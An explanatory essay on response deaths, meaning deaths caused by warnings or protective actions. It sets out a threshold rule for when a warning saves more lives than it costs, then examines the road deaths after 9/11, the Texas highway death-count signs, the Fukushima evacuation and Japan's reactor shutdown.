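# When warnings about a hazard cause more deaths than the hazard itself

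## How a warning can kill and how the deaths are counted

Weather services, health agencies and drug regulators routinely warn the public about dangers so that people can protect themselves. But taking precautions can be dangerous too. People who flee a storm can crash on the way, and people who stop taking a medicine because of a reported side effect still have the illness it was treating. In a few well-documented cases, the response seems to have killed more people than the danger did, and critics have concluded that the officials or scientists should not have given the warning.

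A warning is sometimes a mistake, but comparing deaths from the hazard with deaths from the response can't show whether it was. If a warning works so well that nobody dies from the hazard, a single death caused by the response makes the warning look deadlier than the hazard. A warning about a disaster that never arrives can produce the same two counts. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how many people would have died if nobody had responded, which nobody can observe. Disaster planners and doctors have long faced this problem. More recently, so have people who warn about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction.

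### Which deaths, and which kind of warning

Suppose engineers think the dam above a town may fail. If the dam breaks and people drown, those are hazard deaths, which the danger itself causes directly. If the town evacuates at night and a bus goes off the mountain road, the passengers' deaths are response deaths, which result from what people did, or were made to do, because of the warning or the fear around it. Averted deaths are the drownings that would have happened if nobody had evacuated, so their number can only be estimated.

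Response deaths are hard to count as well. An elderly patient who dies three weeks after a hurried hospital evacuation may or may not have died because of it. A doctor, coroner or committee can judge the cause of each death individually, or a statistician can compare all the deaths in a period with the number expected in ordinary times and attribute the excess to the response. Case-by-case judgement misses deaths that nobody thought to connect with the warning. The statistical comparison includes those deaths, but it also includes any rise in deaths from unrelated causes during the same period.

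People also use "warning" for at least four different things. In a warning in the strict sense, someone describes a danger and lets listeners decide what to do. In an order, the authorities decide for them, as when police evacuate a town or a ministry suspends a vaccine. A scare is an alarm based on poor evidence, so there may be little or no hazard to avert. Finally, an event can frighten people without anyone warning them.

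An order can cause deaths even among people who are not afraid. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, mention a possible example from England. After a train crash at Hatfield in October 2000, the rail regulator imposed speed restrictions that caused long delays. Some observers claimed that frustrated passengers switched to the roads, where the risk per journey is higher, and that extra deaths followed.

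Real cases tend to involve more than one cause. A careful warning can lead a nervous official to give an order, and a newspaper can turn the same warning into a scare. Separating the causes is still useful because they need different remedies. If patients die because an official had a hospital emptied overnight, more ambulances might have saved them, while gentler wording in the original warning might not have.

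### Five routes from a message to a death

A warning causes deaths most directly when people die from the protective action itself. For example, people may die in car crashes during an evacuation, or a frail person may not survive being moved. These deaths are the easiest to connect with the warning because they usually happen soon after it and in the same place.

A substitute risk is the danger people take on when they avoid the one they heard about. It can be much larger than the original risk without seeming so. Ayton and colleagues cite figures for London in 2004 of 152.7 deaths per billion trips by bicycle and 9.44 per billion by underground train. A commuter who gives up the underground for fear of bombs and cycles to work therefore takes on about sixteen times the ordinary risk of death per trip. The switch would make the commuter safer only if bombs added more than about 143 deaths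 per billion underground trips.

A warning can also lead people to refuse a vaccine or stop a treatment that protects them. The deaths may come months or years later, and the death certificates will list the disease without mentioning the warning. Spillover, the spread of distrust or fear from the thing warned about to other things, makes these deaths even harder to count. For example, doubts about one vaccine can lower the uptake of another that nobody had criticised.

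The remaining route doesn't depend on any decision by the hearer. The message itself can distract people when they need to concentrate, or distress them enough to harm them. This is the only one of the five routes for which there is something close to an experiment, on highways in Texas, though it sounds the least plausible.

### The warning threshold

Whether to warn comes down, in its simplest form, to comparing two numbers. Let p be the probability that the hazard strikes, L the number of people it would kill if nobody responded, e the share of those deaths that a response prevents, and R the number of response deaths. On average a warning then saves p × e × L lives and costs R lives. It is worth giving, if lives are all that matters, when

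p × e × L > R

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the probability of the hazard above which a warning is expected to save more lives than it costs. This is the warning threshold:

threshold = R / (e × L)

In the dam example, 1,000 people drown if the dam fails with everyone at home. An evacuation would save half of them (some will refuse to leave, others will leave too late), so e is 0.5. The evacuation itself kills 20, so the threshold is 20 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 4%. If the engineers estimate a 10% probability of failure, a warning saves 50 lives in expectation and causes 20 deaths, so they should give it.

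| | Hazard deaths | Response deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, dam holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No warning, dam fails | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Warning, dam holds | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Warning, dam fails | 500 | 20 | 520 |

Weighting the rows by their probabilities gives an average of 100 deaths without a warning and 70 with one. But nine times in ten the dam holds, and then the only deaths to count are the 20 from the evacuation.

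A longer series of warnings may look no better. If the engineers face ten such dams, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten hold. There would then be 200 response deaths and no deaths from dam failure, even though all ten decisions were correct.

So an excess of response deaths over hazard deaths is not by itself evidence for or against the warning. If the probability of failure had been 1%, the warning would have been wrong, but the count would almost always have been the same, with 20 deaths from the response and none from the hazard. Judging the decision requires considering what people could have known about p, e, L and R on the day. For instance, judging the 2011 evacuation around the Fukushima nuclear plant requires an estimate of what would have happened to the residents if they had stayed.

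The rule is crude because it counts only deaths, treats R as the same whether or not the hazard strikes, and needs a value for p, which is often disputed. But people don't have to agree on whether p is 10% or 30% if they all agree that it is above the 4% threshold.

The threshold can also change. With more buses and a departure in daylight, R might fall to 10 and the threshold to 2%. If instead an evacuation could prevent only a tenth of the drownings, the threshold would rise to 20%, and the same warning at a 10% probability would kill more people than it saved. If repeated false alarms (warnings of events that then do not happen) lead people to stay put, e is lower the next time. In a pure scare, p is close to zero, so almost any number of response deaths is too many.

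### Road deaths after 11 September 2001

All of this assumes that somebody can measure R. The most famous attempt concerns fear caused by an event rather than by a warning. On 11 September 2001, hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States, killing about 3,000 people. The attacks frightened many Americans away from flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suspected that some of them drove instead and died on the road.

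Psychologists use the term "dread risk" for a low-probability event that kills many people at once. People avoid such risks more strongly than risks that kill as many people a few at a time. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, Gigerenzer (2004) estimated that 353 additional people died on American roads in the last three months of 2001 because people avoided flying, more than the 256 passengers who died on the four hijacked flights.

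Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, extended the count to a full year. His baseline was the average number of fatal crashes for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000, plus nine a month because the first eight months of 2001 had run about that far above the average. From October 2001 to September 2002, fatal crashes exceeded this baseline by 1,505, which is 1,595 deaths at 1.06 deaths per fatal crash.

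Other researchers re-estimated the extra deaths for the original three months using a different baseline. Instead of the five-year average, they took the change in road deaths between January to August 2000 and the same months of 2001, and assumed that trend would have continued into the autumn. They arrived at 1,018 extra deaths, nearly three times Gigerenzer's 353. Both baselines are defensible. An average over several years smooths out odd years but is slow to reflect a recent change, while a one-year trend captures the change along with anything unusual about that year.

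J. C. Su and colleagues, whose 2009 analysis Ayton and colleagues summarise, doubted that there was a national effect. Gigerenzer had pointed to a 2.9% rise in miles driven in the last three months of 2001 over the same months of 2000. But American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so Su's team thought the rise was about what one would expect. They found no significant national increase in road deaths. They found a significant increase in the Northeast, where the attacks had happened, but no matching increase in driving there. Citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs had also risen in the region. Su's team attributed the additional deaths to stress, arguing that frightened people drove worse.

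Gigerenzer and a co-author answered with figures for each state. Miles driven per inhabitant had risen by 27.2 a month in the autumn of 2001, compared with an average rise of 9.9 in the same months of the previous five years. Deaths rose most in the states where driving rose most, and closeness to New York City did not predict the increase. This looks like the better analysis, partly because Su's national test of miles driven used only nine monthly totals, too few to detect a moderate rise reliably. It does not rule out that stress also caused some deaths.

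Even a reliable count of extra deaths would not show who died or why. In a reply to the 2004 paper, Oliver Kuss raised the possibility of an ecological fallacy, the error of drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. The totals show that Americans flew less, drove more and died on the road in greater numbers, but someone would have to examine the individual deaths to learn whether the people who died would otherwise have flown.

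The indirect evidence on this is mixed. Driving rose most on rural interstate highways, the roads travellers would use instead of flying. It rose there by 5.2% in the last three months of 2001, compared with about 1% earlier in the year. An analysis that Ayton and colleagues cite also found a stronger upturn in fatal crashes among drivers from out of state. But the recount that produced 1,018 deaths placed most of them on local roads, where driving rarely replaces a flight, and pedestrians and cyclists were over-represented. Some people may also have driven only because new security checks had made flying slower and more tiresome, not because they were afraid.

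It seems likely that road deaths rose, and some of the increase probably came from people who would otherwise have flown, but how much is unknown. The figure of about 1,600 is an estimate of excess deaths against one particular baseline, and Gigerenzer himself cautioned that a non-experimental study cannot exclude every other explanation. Newspapers that present it as the number of Americans killed by fear of flying claim more than the evidence supports.

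People responded differently to attacks elsewhere. After bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they also drove less, and fatal crashes fell. In London, where bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people in July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer underground journeys than expected over the following months and 10.6% more cycling on the main roads surveyed. In the second half of that year, 214 more cyclists were injured or killed than their model predicted, with no detectable increase in car casualties. Cycling is much cheaper than driving in central London, and the number of deaths caused by fear of an attack depends a good deal on which alternatives are convenient.

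Ayton and colleagues point out that switching away from planes or underground trains looks foolish in hindsight because no further attack succeeded, but nobody could be sure of that at the time. Fourteen weeks after the American attacks, somebody tried and failed to blow up another airliner in flight. Two weeks after the London bombs, four more attempts on the city's transport also failed. Had such attacks continued and succeeded, p would have been far higher, and under the threshold rule some of the people who changed their habits might have been right.

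### Death counts on Texas road signs

The studies of terrorism cannot separate the effects of a message from those of the event that prompted it. Doing so requires a message that appears on a schedule unrelated to the danger, and Texas created one by accident. In 2012 the state's transport department, TxDOT, announced that it would display the year's running total of road deaths on more than 700 electronic highway signs for one week each month. A typical message read "1669 deaths this year on Texas roads". The department wanted to remind drivers to give the road their full attention.

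In most states, operators display a death count when they have nothing more urgent to show. This tends to be when the roads are quiet and safe, so a simple comparison would make the signs look better than they are. Texas instead displayed the counts on a schedule, in the week before the monthly meeting of the Transportation Commission, which allowed the economist Jonathan Hall and the accounting professor Joshua Madsen to test the signs' effect. In *Can behavioral interventions be too salient* (2020), a working paper whose final version appeared in *Science* in 2022, they compared crashes in that week with crashes in the rest of the month on the same stretch of road, at the same hour and on the same day of the week, adjusting for rain and holidays. Their data covered 886 signs, with 31 months from before the campaign and 65 months during it.

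During the campaign weeks, there were 1.36% more crashes over the 10 kilometres after a sign. The signs showed the death count for only about 19 minutes of each hour in those weeks, because operators also had other uses for them. Allowing for this, Hall and Madsen estimated that displaying the count raised crashes by 4.5% to 7.9%. *Can behavioral interventions be too salient*, the Cato Institute's summary of a later version, gives 4.5%.

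They checked in two ways whether those weeks were just more dangerous for driving. Crashes did not rise on the road leading up to a sign, where drivers had not yet seen it, though they could test this only at signs with no other sign shortly before them. Crashes also did not rise in the corresponding weeks before the campaign began in August 2012.

Hall and Madsen think the signs distracted drivers. The effect grew with the number of deaths displayed. It was largest in January, when the signs showed the full total for the previous year, and fell by 11 percentage points in February, when the count restarted from a low figure. When the counts were lowest, there were fewer crashes than usual. The extra crashes involved several vehicles, as one would expect if drivers were drifting out of lane or braking late, and they clustered on complicated stretches of road. Missing-person alerts on the same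 signs had no significant effect, which suggests that the content mattered, not just the act of reading.

The estimate of deaths is much weaker than the estimate of crashes. Hall and Madsen calculated 2,600 additional crashes and 16 additional deaths a year in Texas, but they inferred the deaths by assuming that fatal crashes increased in the same proportion as other crashes. Only 0.58% of crashes are fatal, too few for the study to detect an effect, and the plausible range for the change in fatal crashes ran from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%. The true number of deaths could be lower if most of the extra crashes were minor collisions between cars in traffic, as their explanation that drivers made small errors suggests.

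The timing is also odd. When Hall and Madsen counted the campaign as starting on the Sunday before its official Monday, the estimated effect rose from 1.36% to 2.17%. Yet in the sign records they had, only 7% to 8% of signs displayed the message on that Sunday. They suspect that operators switched it on early more often in the years for which most of the records are missing. They may be right, but something besides the signs could also have caused more crashes on those Sundays.

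TxDOT's spokeswoman told the Texas Standard that there were "too many unknowns to draw any firm conclusions", including the assumptions about drivers' psychology, and that the department had not displayed death counts for quite some time. Jerry Ullman, an engineer at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute who wrote a commentary on the study for *Science*, was more sympathetic. In the Michigan Department of Transportation's podcast episode *New research yields surprises on traffic safety messages* (2022), he questioned whether drivers process larger and smaller death counts differently, but he agreed that a large number added to other words could overload them.

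Results from other states are less alarming. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Avoid Using Safety-Related Message Content on Dynamic Message Signs* (2022) reports that a Michigan State University team found no statistically significant effect of safety messages on crash rates in Michigan. In Virginia, Cardazzi's *Messaging and Driving* (2021) found that safety slogans were no worse than the travel times and toll prices the signs usually showed. Signs that cycled between several pages of text did raise crashes there, whatever the text was about. Cardazzi offers this as an alternative explanation for the Texas result, but it does not easily explain the drop every February. A slogan about seat belts is also milder than a death count in the thousands, so the Virginia and Texas messages are not directly comparable.

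The Texas signs fail the decision rule in an unusual way. More than 3,000 people die on the state's roads in a typical year, so p was effectively 1. Hall and Madsen's figure already accounts for any crashes avoided because the signs made some drivers more careful, and the total still rose. The problem was e, because a driver who learns that 1,669 people have died has no specific way to respond, whereas a driver who reads of a crash ahead can slow down. Madsen told the Michigan podcast that he had no objection to shocking people and had been moved by a wrecked car displayed at a rest stop with the story of the teenager who died in it. He was parked when he saw it, so he could take a few minutes before driving on.

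## The Fukushima evacuation, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The flood disabled the cooling systems, and over the next few days three reactors melted down and released radioactive material. The authorities evacuated people to protect them from radiation, and the evacuation killed some of them, mostly hospital patients and care-home residents. Researchers broadly agree that the evacuation killed more people than the radiation did. It is less clear how many people the evacuation killed, and whether it was therefore a mistake.

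On the evening of 11 March, Fukushima Prefecture told everyone within 2 km of the plant to leave, and the national government soon extended this to 3 km. The government extended the radius to 10 km early the next morning and to 20 km that evening, a few hours after a hydrogen explosion wrecked the building around one reactor. On 15 March it told people living 20 to 30 km away to stay indoors, and ten days later it encouraged them to leave if they could. In April it also ordered people out of more distant places where they would otherwise have received at least 20 millisieverts of radiation in a year.

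### Hospitals and care homes inside 20 kilometres

*Evacuation Effect on Excess Mortality among Institutionalized Elderly* (Yasumura, 2014) reports that the 20 km zone contained seven hospitals with 1,240 patients and 34 homes for the elderly with 1,770 residents. Most of the zone's population had left by 13 March, but about 840 inpatients remained. Twelve of them died during the evacuation and 50 soon after it. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* (Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after evacuation and 17 more within three months. Some patients are in both counts, so the two cannot be added together.

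Futaba Hospital, 4.6 km from the plant, had the worst losses. *Importance of individualized disaster preparedness for hospitalized or institutionalized patients* reports that 39 of its 338 patients died during the emergency evacuation. Most of them were bedridden or could not move without help. The hospital was short of staff, communication failures delayed the departure, and the journey was long. *Case study of medical evacuation before and after the Fukushima Daiichi* adds that the patients went first to a general evacuation centre with healthy people and only later to other hospitals. By the end of March, 50 people from the hospital and its adjoining nursing home had died. Only one of the four hospitals in the zone that should have had a concrete evacuation plan had one.

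Hospital care began to fail before patients were moved. *Importance of continuing health care before emergency hospital evacuation* describes an 86-year-old man in a hospital within 5 km of the plant who needed oxygen, intravenous feeding and regular suction of his airway. Too few staff remained to treat his pneumonia properly, and he died before his evacuation began. The evacuation may have caused his death, since it contributed to the hospital's staff shortage, but the earthquake had also disrupted supplies and infrastructure.

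The care homes inside the zone lost more people than the hospitals, over a longer period. Yasumura counted 349 deaths among their residents in the year after the accident, compared with 141 in the year before. Mortality was 3.1 times the earlier level in the first three months, 1.8 times in the next three and 1.4 times in the remaining six. According to an earlier report on the same homes, pneumonia was the most common cause of death, and cold and poor food during the relocation had contributed. The size of the increase is uncertain because Yasumura's breakdown by type of home lists 187 deaths before the accident in two types alone, which is more than the stated total of 141. If 187 were the correct total, deaths would have risen by a factor of about 1.9, not 2.5.

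### Care homes outside the compulsory zone

Minamisoma, a city north of the plant, had eight care homes, all more than 20 km from the plant. Nobody ordered them to evacuate, but all eight had emptied within two weeks. Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, attribute this to growing fear of radiation and the breakdown of deliveries of food, petrol and medical supplies. Tsubokura (2018), in *Secondary health issues associated with the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident*, reports that the number of medical staff at work in Minamisoma's hospitals also fell to about a third of the usual level.

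The two reasons are hard to separate, because fear of radiation probably helped keep staff and deliveries away. Even a manager with no fear of radiation might have concluded that the residents couldn't stay. Matsumoto and colleagues describe hospitals in the sheltering zone that tried to follow the instruction to stay indoors, ran out of supplies and staff, and then had to evacuate in a hurry.

Nomura and colleagues obtained records from five of the eight homes, covering 715 people who had lived in them in the previous five years. Of these, 328 were residents on the day of the earthquake, and 75 of them died during the follow-up, which ended between August 2011 and February 2012. The death rate was 2.68 times the rate before the earthquake, with a plausible range of 2.04 to 3.49.

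The homes varied widely around this average. The table below gives each home's hazard ratio, which compares death rates. A ratio of 2 means that residents died at twice the rate they had before the earthquake, after allowing for age, sex and how much care they needed. The other columns come mostly from interviews with the people who ran the homes.

| Home | Food and heating before leaving | Government help with the move | Continuity of care after the move | Average number of moves | Hazard ratio (plausible range) |
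|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor food, no heating | No | Poor | 2.9 | 2.88 (1.74–4.76) |
| 2 | Poor food, no heating | No | Poor | 2.6 | 2.40 (1.24–4.67) |
| 3 | Good food, heating | No | Poor | 3.1 | 1.39 (0.69–2.81) |
| 4 | Good food, heating | Yes | Good | 1.7 | 2.37 (1.49–3.76) |
| 5 | Good food, heating | Yes | Good | 1.0 | 0.77 (0.34–1.76) |

Home 5 moved its residents once, about 240 km, in suitable vehicles and with government support, and its death rate did not rise. Homes 1, 2 and 3 moved theirs 300 km or more without support, to places that were not ready for them, where residents slept on thin floor mattresses and there were no medical supplies for three days. Home 4 was also well organised, but its death rate more than doubled. It provided intensive care for very frail people, while Home 5 was a rehabilitation home with its own medical service. With only five homes, nobody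 can tell how much of the difference was due to how the evacuation was carried out and how much to the residents.

The distance residents travelled made no measurable difference to the death rate, but the rate was 1.94 times as high for the first move as for later ones. The hurried departure may have done the most harm. Nomura and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that the frailest residents died after the first move and only stronger people went through the second and third.

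The study also had no comparison group of residents who lived through the earthquake and stayed, so stress from the disaster itself could have caused some of the deaths. Nomura, Blangiardo and colleagues' follow-up, *Post-nuclear disaster evacuation and survival amongst elderly people in Fukushima* (2016), included such a group among 1,215 residents of seven facilities, some of which had not evacuated. Living through the disaster had little detectable effect on mortality (a ratio of 1.10, with an uncertainty range that includes no effect). Evacuated residents died at 1.82 times the rate of those who were not evacuated, and the first move carried 3.37 times the risk of death of staying.

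This is much better evidence that evacuation caused deaths. However, the homes that stayed open were in Soma, further from the plant, and probably kept their staff and supplies more easily. Some of the difference may therefore be due to the breakdown of services in Minamisoma, which would have harmed residents even if they had stayed.

### Days of life lost

The deaths from the evacuation are hard to compare with the harm that radiation would have done to people who stayed, because the evacuation killed very old people within weeks, whereas radiation might give a young care worker cancer forty years later. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher*, therefore counted days of life lost for 191 residents and 184 staff of three Minamisoma nursing homes, giving every day the same weight whoever lost it.

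Murakami and colleagues first estimated the daily death rate among evacuated nursing-home residents. It was about 0.03% before the disaster and about 0.24% in the 90 days afterwards. In two nursing homes in Soma that did not evacuate, the rate rose from about 0.04% to 0.09%. The researchers then compared survival curves from before and after the disaster to estimate how much life was lost. The evacuated residents lost 11,000 days in total, or about 58 days each. Applying the increase seen in Soma to the same residents gave a total of 880 days, which they would presumably have lost even without an evacuation.

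Radiation doses here are given in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that accounts for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. The average person receives about 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources. A dose of several thousand mSv in a short time can kill within weeks. Below about 100 mSv, any increase in cancer is too small to measure reliably, so researchers extrapolate from people who received higher doses, mainly atomic bomb survivors.

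The usual extrapolation is a straight line down to zero, so half the dose carries half the risk and no dose is completely safe. A common rule of thumb is a 5% risk of fatal cancer per 1,000 mSv. If 10,000 people each receive 50 mSv, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 25. The same calculation gives 25 deaths among a million people who each receive 0.5 mSv, though nobody could detect them. The physicist James Mc Laughlin argues in *Should the current radiation protection paradigm and its recommendations be modified* (2024) that this assumption is speculative at low doses because cells can repair some of the damage. If he is right, the radiation estimates below are too high.

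Murakami and colleagues assumed that new cancers rise in proportion to radiation dose. They assumed that cancer deaths, which determine the days of life lost, rise slightly faster than dose. This makes little difference here, since five times the dose produces 5.3 times the loss. They compared the actual evacuation with three alternatives: leaving on 20 June after three months of preparation, staying and receiving 20 mSv in the first year, or staying and receiving 100 mSv. These two doses are the ends of the range that international guidelines use for emergencies.

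| Days of life lost | Rapid evacuation, 22 March | Planned evacuation, 20 June | Staying, 20 mSv | Staying, 100 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, from evacuation | 11,000 | Unknown | – | – |
| Residents, from radiation | 0.01 | 1.7 | 100 | 530 |
| Staff, from radiation | 0.1 | 26 | 1,000 | 5,300 |
| Total | 11,000 | 27 | 1,100 | 5,800 |

The study's famous contrast between 11,000 and 27 days does not compare a hasty evacuation with a planned one. The 27 days include only the life lost to three more months of radiation, which would have added about half a millisievert per person. Murakami and colleagues could not estimate how many residents would have died in a planned evacuation, or while waiting for it in a city short of nurses and medicine. The columns for staying also leave out deaths from these shortages.

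The figure of 11,000 days comes from the three homes that did worst, numbers 1, 2 and 4 in the earlier table, where mortality had clearly risen. Murakami and colleagues had reasonable grounds for leaving out the other two, since one was outside the sheltering zone and the other was a different type of home. In other respects they probably understated the case against rapid evacuation, because they counted only the first 90 days of extra deaths and made generous assumptions about the harm from radiation.

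Their figures allow a rough estimate of the radiation dose that would have justified a hurried evacuation. Subtracting the 880 days leaves about 10,100 days lost to the evacuation. At 5,800 days per 100 mSv, residents and staff would have lost as many days by staying as they did by leaving if the dose had been about 175 mSv. This is the warning threshold from the dam example, expressed as a dose. If the risk really is proportional to dose, a one-in-ten chance of 1,750 mSv would carry the same expected loss as a certain dose of 175 mSv, although at 1,750 mSv radiation sickness would add to the cancers.

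A dose of 100 mSv would shorten the life of a 20-year-old female care worker by 49 days on average, and that of an 80-year-old female resident by 1.4 days. For the residents alone, the break-even dose would be around 1,900 mSv. The staff had far more to gain from leaving, though the study did not measure evacuation losses among them. But the residents could not stay without staff, so keeping residents in place would have meant asking younger people to accept most of the radiation risk.

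### What the official count includes

Japan also officially counts disaster-related deaths, which are deaths that a local committee has certified as an indirect result of a disaster. The news agency Jiji Press, in *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026), reported 3,810 such deaths from the 2011 disaster as of the end of 2025. About 2,300 were from Fukushima Prefecture, more than from the two other badly hit prefectures, Miyagi and Iwate, combined. Yet the earthquake and tsunami directly killed about 1,600 people in Fukushima, compared with more than 14,000 in the other two. The nuclear accident and the long displacement that followed are the obvious explanation.

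The figure of 3,810 covers deaths from the whole disaster, not just the nuclear evacuation, and includes people in Miyagi and Iwate whose homes the tsunami had destroyed. In Fukushima, too, some people would have had to live in shelters even if there had been no nuclear accident. The newspaper Tokyo Shimbun tried to count only deaths linked to the accident and had reached 1,368 by March 2016.

The category of disaster-related death exists so that bereaved families can receive condolence money, which is 5 million yen if the person who died was the main breadwinner and 2.5 million yen otherwise. A committee considers a death only if the family applies, and applying takes a lot of paperwork, including medical certificates. Yamamura, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Disaster-related deaths*, point out that an old person who lived alone and left no relatives may never be counted.

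Overcounting is possible too, because Japan has no national standard for deciding what caused a death. Committees using criteria drawn up after a 2004 earthquake presumed that a death more than six months after a disaster was unrelated to it. Minamisoma adopted looser rules. Its committee can certify a death at any time if the disaster "even slightly hastened" it (Yamamoto, Sawano and colleagues, 2025, *Necessity of long-term support after disasters*). Deaths of frail people can easily meet that standard. The count also treats the death of a healthy 40-year-old the same as that of a dying 95-year-old who would have lived only another week.

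By 2022 Minamisoma had certified 520 indirect disaster-related deaths, compared with 636 deaths from the tsunami in the city. Yoshida, Sawano and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Disaster‐Related Deaths Among Hemodialysis Patients*, describe 13 of the 520, all people with kidney failure who depended on a machine to clean their blood. The connection to the evacuation is easy to see for an 80-year-old man who could not continue this treatment after he evacuated and died 23 days after the disaster. It is harder to see for a 72-year-old woman who struggled to find a hospital that could treat her three times a week, developed dementia and died 1,601 days after the disaster. The evacuation may well have shortened her life, but kidney failure often kills people of her age within a few years.

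The committee's judgements can be checked against the total number of deaths. Tsubokura summarises a study of everyone in Soma and Minamisoma that left out direct deaths from the earthquake and tsunami. Mortality rose in every age group in the first month and stayed high for three months among women aged 85 and over. There was no clear rise after that, up to the end of 2015. Yet 37.8% of Minamisoma's certified deaths came more than six months after the disaster. Both findings could be correct, because around 200 late deaths spread over several years would be hard to see in the totals, especially if some people who died in the first month would otherwise have died in those years.

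Later health data are mixed. Diabetes became more common, particularly among evacuees. But Kosaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in long-term life expectancy and years of life lost*, found that between 2006–2010 and 2012–2015 men's life expectancy rose by 1.64 years in districts that included areas under evacuation orders and by 0.88 years elsewhere in the prefecture. They left out 2011, when the evacuation did most of its damage, and the early deaths of the frailest people could make the survivors look healthier. Still, the result makes it unlikely that displacement kept killing large numbers of people for years.

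Deaths from radiation are much rarer. UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, concluded in 2021 that no documented harm to the health of Fukushima's residents was directly attributable to radiation from the accident, and it did not expect a detectable rise in cancer. Some deaths are still possible, because the straight-line assumption implies a number too small to detect. One projection from 2012 put the eventual total at 130. In 2018 the Japanese government recognised radiation as the cause of one plant worker's death from lung cancer. Like the certificates for disaster-related deaths, this was a decision about compensation, and it does not prove that radiation caused the cancer.

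The response probably caused more than a thousand deaths, compared with one death from radiation recognised so far. The exact ratio means little, because the official category is loosely defined and the evacuation itself kept radiation doses down.

### The reactor shutdown

People outside Fukushima may have died from the response too. By May 2012 every nuclear reactor in Japan had stopped, and power companies were burning more imported coal, oil and gas. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimate that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and that at least 1,280 people in 21 large cities died as a result between 2011 and 2014. Extrapolated to the whole country, the estimate is over 4,500 deaths. It depends on four steps, some better supported than others.

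The nuclear shutdown raised electricity prices. Between January 2011 and December 2014, household prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region and 33% in Hokkaido, which had both relied heavily on nuclear power. They rose by 15% in Chugoku, where only 3% of electricity had been nuclear. The shutdown can't explain the whole increase, because prices also rose by 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, and oil was expensive in those years. Neidell and colleagues nevertheless attribute the deaths from the average price rise to the shutdown.

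Next, higher prices have to reduce consumption. A 10% rise in price cut electricity use by about 3% two months later, roughly the time people take to receive a higher bill and react. The effect was clearer in winter than in summer. The data exclude people living alone, including elderly people who may be among the most vulnerable to cold.

The third step, that cold weather kills, is well established. In these cities, each additional hour below 0°C raised the death rate by 0.028% compared with an hour at a mild temperature. For the last step, which is new, Neidell and colleagues found that a 10% rise in electricity prices increased the effect of each freezing hour by about a third. Prices were 5.8% higher on average, which accounts for 320 of the 1,683 cold-related deaths a year, or 1,280 over four years.

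Neidell and colleagues compared each city with itself in different years and seasons, which rules out many other explanations. The extra deaths were from heart and circulatory disease, which is medically plausible. However, higher prices had no significant effect between 0 and 4°C, though those temperatures also raised mortality. The effect therefore comes entirely from freezing hours, and few of these cities have many. The Tokyo region had 43 a year and the Hokkaido region had 2,011. Sapporo, the only Hokkaido city in the study, has about a twentieth of the sample's population but more than half of its total exposure to freezing hours. Households there often heat with kerosene or gas, so the price of electricity ought to matter less to them. They found a similar effect when they left out the northern cities, which makes the effect more credible but leaves the number of deaths in Sapporo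 uncertain.

The national figure is even weaker, because it assumes that the rest of Japan has the same temperatures as the 21 cities and reacts to prices in the same way. Neidell and colleagues scaled up the deaths in proportion to population from these cities, which contain 28% of Japan's people. Their claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident also depends on this extrapolation, because the 1,280 deaths they estimated for the cities are slightly fewer than the 1,232 evacuation deaths and 130 projected radiation deaths combined.

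Higher electricity prices plausibly killed some people, perhaps many hundreds. If so, these are response deaths that no committee would certify, because no family could know that the price of electricity caused a relative's heart attack. The estimate excludes any deaths from the additional air pollution. It also leaves out any reduction in the risk of another accident, so it cannot by itself show that closing the reactors caused more deaths than it prevented.

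### What officials could have known in March 2011

The evacuation can be defended on the grounds that officials had to act without reliable radiation measurements and without knowing whether engineers would regain control of the plant. Two more reactor buildings exploded on 14 and 15 March. On 25 March the chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, Shunsuke Kondo, gave the government a worst-case scenario in which it might have to move everyone within 170 km and help people to leave from as far away as 250 km, an area that includes Tokyo. Murakami and colleagues state that they do not consider the homes' decision to leave inappropriate.

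Larger doses were possible. At the symposium that Matsumoto and colleagues report, Shogo Takahara of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency presented simulations of four kinds of accident. In two of them, a large late release and a release like the one from Fukushima's second reactor, people within 30 km could receive more than 100 mSv. In the two milder ones, this was unlikely even if nobody took shelter. Staying indoors for two days reduced the first week's dose to about 40% of the outdoor dose when most of the dose came from iodine and caesium, and to about 60% when most came from radioactive gases, which irradiate people through the roof.

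Sheltering therefore helps a good deal, but it would not make a very large release safe, and it works only if someone keeps bringing food, fuel and medicine. Leaving was reasonable for most people inside the 20 km zone. Healthy adults and children can travel with little risk, and UNSCEAR estimates that leaving spared adults in the worst-affected places several tens of millisieverts. But a frail 85-year-old in Minamisoma faced little risk from radiation and a high risk from the journey. The decision rule from the dam example gives different answers for these two groups, so a single instruction for everyone within a given distance was bound to be wrong for some.

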